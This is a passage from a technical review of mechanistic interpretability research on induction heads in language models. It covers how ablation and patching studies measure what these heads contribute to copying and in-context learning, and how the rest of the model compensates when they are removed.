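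The unused tokens in Gemma 3 pose a different problem because their vectors are so alike. If the small differences between them lie outside the bridge, the heads cannot tell the tokens apart. Song and colleagues' results do not show whether this happens, because they tested their small model on the same 64 tokens it had trained on, and the larger models on random tokens from those models' vocabularies.

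The table compares the two-head design with the trained circuits. No single model is known to have all the properties in the right-hand column.

| | Two-head design | Trained circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Which tokens match | Only the same token | Mainly the same token, though one head also attends to tokens that often repeat, without any match |
| Span of the match | One token | About three tokens in one two-layer model, and patterns of up to five in another |
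| How the earlier head finds the previous token | By position alone | Mostly by position, with exceptions for certain tokens |
| Number of paths | One each for the query, key and value | Several through the first-layer heads, and many interchangeable heads in larger models |
| What the heads compare | Whole embeddings | Mainly the part that reaches a small shared subspace |
| How exactly they copy | Every token raises its own logit equally | Tokens raise their own logits on average, but individual tokens may be exceptions |

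## What models lose when induction heads are ablated or patched

A head's weights and its attention on random tokens show what the head can do. To find out whether a model relies on the head, researchers change the head's output while the model runs and measure how the predictions change. Removing induction heads usually damages copying and often damages other tasks. The size of the damage depends on which heads researchers remove, what replaces their output, and how well the rest of the model compensates.

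### How ablation and patching work

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros, which also removes any constant part of the output. If a head writes nearly the same vector at every position, that vector carries almost no information about the text. However, later layers were trained with it present, so removing it could disrupt them.

Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of other texts. This keeps the constant part of the output and removes only the part that depends on the current text. The average depends on which texts the researchers choose, and it may be unlike any output the head produces on a real text.

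Resampling ablation replaces the head's output with its output on one other, randomly chosen text. Causal scrubbing does the same for whole sets of paths. The replacement is realistic but can push the model towards a wrong answer.

All three methods test whether a head is necessary while everything else stays in place. Activation patching can also test whether a head's output is enough to restore some of the answer. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, where an earlier passage reveals the answer, and on a corrupted prompt, where it does not, then copies the head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run. The two tests can give different results if two heads do the same job, because removing either one may change little, although patching in either one restores the answer.

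Researchers also use the same names for different operations. For zero ablation, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) sets the head's attention scores to minus infinity, while *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) leaves the attention weights alone and zeroes the head's output. Because softmax makes the weights add up to one, blocking attention to some positions increases it at others. Zeroing the output avoids this side effect.

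### The first ablations, in small models

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, removing one head at a time from models with one to six layers at many points in training. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over 10,000 texts. By this measure, induction heads produced almost all the in-context learning in the models without feed-forward layers.

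The main results in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" use a "pattern-preserving" ablation. The researchers first ran the intact model and recorded where every head attended. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and forced all the other heads to keep their recorded attention. This isolates what the head contributes to the output, but it hides the main contribution of a previous-token head, which is to let induction heads find the right position. In the two-head circuit, removing the previous-token head this way would leave the induction head's attention intact, so copying would continue.

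Removing most of the other heads appeared to increase in-context learning by this score. Olsson and colleagues explain that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the context, so damaging its general knowledge leaves more for the context to add. For example, if an ablation raises the loss by 0.3 on the 50th token and by 0.2 on the 500th, the measured in-context learning improves by 0.1, although both predictions are worse.

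They graded their evidence by type of model, taking into account their other experiments as well as the ablations.

| Claim about in-context learning | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

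The evidence is strongest for attention-only models because their logits are essentially a sum of contributions from the heads and the direct path, and the direct path cannot use earlier context. In models with feed-forward layers, one computation may need several heads at once, so the effect of removing a single head no longer measures that head's share. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate their large models. The computation needed to test every head grows faster than model size, so a model 1,000 times larger needs roughly 10,000 times as much.

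Adam Scherlis's comment on the paper describes a test on Redwood's two-layer attention-only models in which researchers replaced a head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much this reduced the loss caused by fully ablating the head. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of that loss. For the induction head, attention to exact one-token matches and to the first token of the text recovered about 65%, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's contribution therefore depended on attention that these rules do not describe.

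### Ablations in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, provided some of the causal evidence for larger models that Olsson and colleagues lacked. They tested Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They scored every head on prefix matching using a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated four times, excluding the 4% most common and 4% least common tokens. They then mean-ablated the top 1% or 3% of heads, which is about 10 or 31 heads in Llama and 23 or 69 in InternLM. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

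The first tasks involved abstract patterns. In the repetition task, the model saw four-letter strings labelled "Foo" if they had the form X H X H and "Bar" if they were random. It then had to label a new string. In another task, the model had to tell fruit-animal pairs from furniture-profession pairs. The table gives accuracy with ten labelled examples in the prompt. Guessing would score about 50%.

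| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| InternLM, repetition | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to about 32%, is the drop of 31.6 percentage points in Llama's first row. Removing 3% of the heads caused falls of up to 39.8 points. The contrast with removing random heads is strong evidence that the models use the high-scoring heads for these tasks. However, the random heads were matched by layer, not by how much each head normally writes, so part of the contrast could come from removing unusually active heads.

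The word-pair task also shows that the heads' role extends beyond exact repetition. No example with the same category combination as the query shared a word with it. For the query "mango shark", for instance, the examples would not include "mango monkey", so the model had to match the query to other pairs that combine a fruit with an animal. Like other inexact matching, this depends on what the model learned about the words in training.

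To test whether the heads' attention pattern matters, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that followed earlier tokens of the same kind. Accuracy fell about as much as when the heads were removed. On Llama's repetition task, blocking the pattern in the top 1% of heads reduced accuracy to 65.3%, compared with 59.7% for removing them. In InternLM, blocking was often worse than removal; with the top 3% of heads, repetition accuracy was 61.2% after blocking and 72.5% after removal. This could be because softmax makes a blocked head attend to other tokens instead, so the head may pass on misleading information.

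The model predicts each label at a colon, and every earlier label also followed a colon, so the block in this test stops the heads from attending to any earlier label, right or wrong. The result therefore shows that the heads need to attend to the labels, but not that they select the right one by matching.

Crosbie and Shutova measured how much adding ten examples to the prompt improved accuracy on ordinary language tasks. In Llama, removing the top 1% of heads eliminated 63.8% of this benefit on a task that involved judging whether sentences are subjective, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On sentiment analysis, accuracy with examples fell below accuracy without them. The pattern held for Llama on every task that benefited from examples except hate-speech detection. When "Foo" and "Bar" replaced the usual labels, so that the model had to learn their meaning from the prompt, removing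 1% of Llama's heads reduced accuracy by around 20%.

### The challenge from function-vector heads

A head that scores well on repeated random tokens may also have other functions, and ablating it removes them all. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) argue in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that function-vector heads, rather than induction heads, are mainly responsible for learning a task from examples. The output of a function-vector head represents the task that the examples demonstrate. If researchers copy this output from a prompt with pairs of opposites into an unrelated prompt, the model may start to produce opposites.

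Few heads rank at the top for both induction and function vectors, but Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads have fairly high induction scores and induction heads have fairly high function-vector scores. Some of the heads that Crosbie and Shutova removed may therefore have done both jobs. If so, their ablation results would overstate how much the tasks depend on matching and copying.

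Yin and Steinhardt disagree with Olsson and colleagues partly because they mean different things by in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt focus on accuracy on tasks with examples, while Olsson and colleagues measure how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) applies both measures to three models. In all three, removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy on tasks with examples more than removing induction heads did, but removing induction heads did more to reduce the advantage of later tokens.

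The effects also changed with position in the text. Beyond the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads hurt early predictions more, but this effect then levelled off, while the effect of removing induction heads kept growing. This would be expected if induction heads rely on repetition, since a longer text contains more earlier passages to copy from.

Ablation also measures only what a trained model relies on. Şahin and colleagues trained models without a reward for copying, and their results suggest that a model might learn the same task another way if training made copying less useful. Induction heads can therefore be important in one model without being the only way for a model to learn in context.

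### Separating token copying from word copying

Feucht and colleagues divide induction heads into token-level heads, which copy one token at a time, and concept-level heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. This distinction matters for unfamiliar tokens because a model has not learned what they mean.

The researchers identified the two types by patching. A clean prompt contains random tokens, a name or phrase of several tokens, a line break, and then the same random tokens again. The corrupted prompt has different tokens before the line break, so the earlier passage no longer shows what comes next. They copied one head's output at the last random token from the clean run into the corrupted run.

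Take "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". At the patched position, the next token is "w". A head that copies only the next token would raise the probability of "w" but have no particular reason to raise "ax", which the model predicts one position later. A head that carries the whole word could raise "ax" as well. The concept score therefore measures the effect on the word's second token, $c_2$. For the token score, random tokens replace the word, and the score measures the effect on the first of them, $r_1$:

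$$\text{token score} = \text{mean}\big[P_{\text{patched}}(r_1)-P_{\text{corrupt}}(r_1)\big]$$

$$\text{concept score} = \text{mean}\big[P_{\text{patched}}(c_2)-P_{\text{corrupt}}(c_2)\big]$$

Few heads ranked highly on both scores, and the scores were not correlated. As a check, the researchers measured whether any head made the second of several random tokens more likely. Some did, but the largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real words. The concept heads therefore seem to carry meaningful units and not just longer strings.

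Token heads and concept heads also attend to different parts of a word. When the next word is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads to "ane". In Llama-2-7B, the token score correlated at 0.63 with an attention score similar to prefix matching. Attention on random tokens is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to which heads cause copying, and studies that choose heads by attention alone may remove a somewhat different set from the heads that do.

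Feucht and colleagues mean-ablated either the top concept heads or the top token heads and tested the models on lists of ten words followed by a second list. Without its top concept heads, Llama-2-7B did worse at producing translations, synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy. Removing its top token heads stopped it from copying random tokens but left the other tasks, including copying English words, intact. When every word was a single token, the effects of the two ablations were less distinct, so token heads may help with meaning-based tasks too.

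Removing 32 token heads, out of 1,024 heads in total, also made Llama-2-7B paraphrase a sentence it was supposed to repeat. It dropped the phrase "not without pleasure" and changed "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3-8B, given a Python loop to copy, wrote a one-line list comprehension with the same function. The researchers chose 32 because removing that many caused paraphrasing without stopping the models from copying altogether, so the number is not a natural boundary between the two types of head.

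Patching between translation prompts confirmed that concept heads carry meaning. When concept heads' outputs from a prompt translating a word from Spanish to Italian were inserted into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese, Llama-2-7B tended to output the Spanish prompt's word in Chinese. Patching function-vector heads instead changed the output language and left the word the same. The two types of head are related, however, since in both Llama models the head with the highest concept score also had the highest function-vector score.

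These results suggest that a model has two ways to copy a familiar word but only one to copy an unfamiliar token. Removing token heads should therefore do more harm on rare or untrained tokens than on ordinary text. The experiments do not test this prediction, because they leave out under-trained tokens.

### Choosing between several successors

In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) studied how pretrained models predict the next token when several different tokens have followed the current one earlier in the sequence. They built sequences from short chunks containing the same tokens in different orders, such as "b c a" and "c b a". After "c", the next token is "a" in the first chunk and "b" in the second, so the model has to use the earlier tokens to identify the chunk.

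The main sequences used eight random tokens from the model's vocabulary in four different orders. Each order appeared eight times, for a total of 256 tokens. A harder version also arranged these eight-token chunks into larger repeating groups. The Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, predicted both kinds of sequence better as they saw more of them.

Some induction heads in later layers increasingly attended to the successor from the right kind of chunk. Saanum and colleagues describe these heads as learning within the prompt, although their weights stay fixed. Induction heads in earlier layers did not improve. When the researchers zero-ablated all the induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance, while the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

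The researchers then looked for heads that supply the wider context. They trained simple classifiers on each head's output to detect whether the current chunk was of the same type as the previous one. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the classifier for one previous-token head in a middle layer was over 90% accurate. When they removed this head, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it was almost unable to pick the successor from the right kind of chunk.

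A previous-token head can supply context from more than one token because it copies from the residual stream, where earlier layers may already have added information about previous tokens. The induction head could still find successors, so it presumably got the basic match from other heads. The circuits in the two-layer models also used a wider context and several routes.

The same later heads also helped in ordinary sentences. After a text about San Antonio and San Francisco, one of them attended more to whichever city fit the sentence, while an early induction head attended about equally to both. The results were similar across 32 prompts.

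Saanum and colleagues emphasise that the heads work on arbitrary tokens that never occur together in natural text. This is good evidence that the heads generalise to novel pairings. However, each of the eight tokens appears 32 times in the prompt and usually comes from the well-trained part of the vocabulary, so the experiment provides little evidence about tokens with poor embeddings.

### Compensation by the rest of the model

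Ablation can also understate a head's importance if other components compensate for its removal. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) demonstrates this for copying. The researchers grouped heads by how strongly their weights connect them, then tested how well a model used a block of 128 random tokens to predict an exact copy of it. In one model, the five heads that passed the usual induction test accounted for only 60.8% of the benefit from repetition. Removing their whole group eliminated nearly all of the benefit, even though the other members had almost no effect individually.

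If ablating a component reduces copying, that component does not necessarily do the copying. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the top induction head from the smallest Pythia model reduced a score for in-context copying by 1.41, but removing the feed-forward block in the same layer reduced it by 2.16. The feed-forward block may be necessary for the model to work at all. Across eight models, the correlation between the strongest head's induction score and how much the model benefited from context was 0.57, which is not statistically significant with so few models.

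Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation directly. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, without passing through later components. If nothing compensates, removing the head should lower the logit by this amount. They define self-repair as the difference between the actual change and the expected one:

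$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* used resampling ablation on individual heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, with ordinary text as input. For many heads in later layers, the components after the ablated head partly compensated for its loss, an effect called self-repair. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. In early layers, removing a head could instead make later components work worse. Yin and Steinhardt found most induction heads in early to middle layers, so ablating an individual induction head could either understate or overstate its contribution.

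Some of the compensation, possibly 30%, comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a helpful head usually shortens the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$, which enlarges everything that remains. If the head is in the last layer and nothing else responds, the change in the correct token's logit is

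$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5 of it, and normalisation scales the remaining logit by $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$, so normalisation alone makes up for more than half of the 0.5 loss. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, $S/S'$ was above 1 in 91% of cases with resampling ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. The choice of ablation method can therefore change how much the model appears to compensate.

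### What ablations could show about unfamiliar tokens

No published study seems to ablate or patch induction heads on rare or untrained tokens, although a limited search could have missed one. Researchers usually test on well-trained tokens, which could also bias which heads they find. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, for example, selects its induction heads using 1,000 common tokens. A head that helps mainly with rare tokens might score low on common ones and so never be ablated.

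Accuracy would be a poor measure for these experiments because an untrained token's very low logit can hide the induction heads' contribution. Changes in logits would reveal it, but layer normalisation distorts them. The formula uses logits centred on zero, and an untrained token's logit can be far below that. With a logit of −10 and the other numbers as before, the change would be $-0.2 - 0.51 = -0.71$. Normalisation would then increase the drop in the logit rather than offset it, and the head would look more important than its direct effect of 0.5. Researchers should therefore report the direct effect alongside the total change.

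Researchers could adapt Feucht and colleagues' token test by making only one token untrained. Making $r_1$ untrained would test copying, while making the random token just before it untrained would test matching. For the matching test, the tokens before the untrained one should differ between the two halves of the prompt. Otherwise, a head that matches several tokens could find the right position without recognising the untrained one.

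Existing experiments could also provide some evidence on rare tokens. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* draws tokens uniformly from the vocabulary, so it includes rare ones. If a model's training data is public, sorting such ablation results by token frequency would show whether the model depends on the same heads for rare and common tokens, and whether other components compensate equally well for both.
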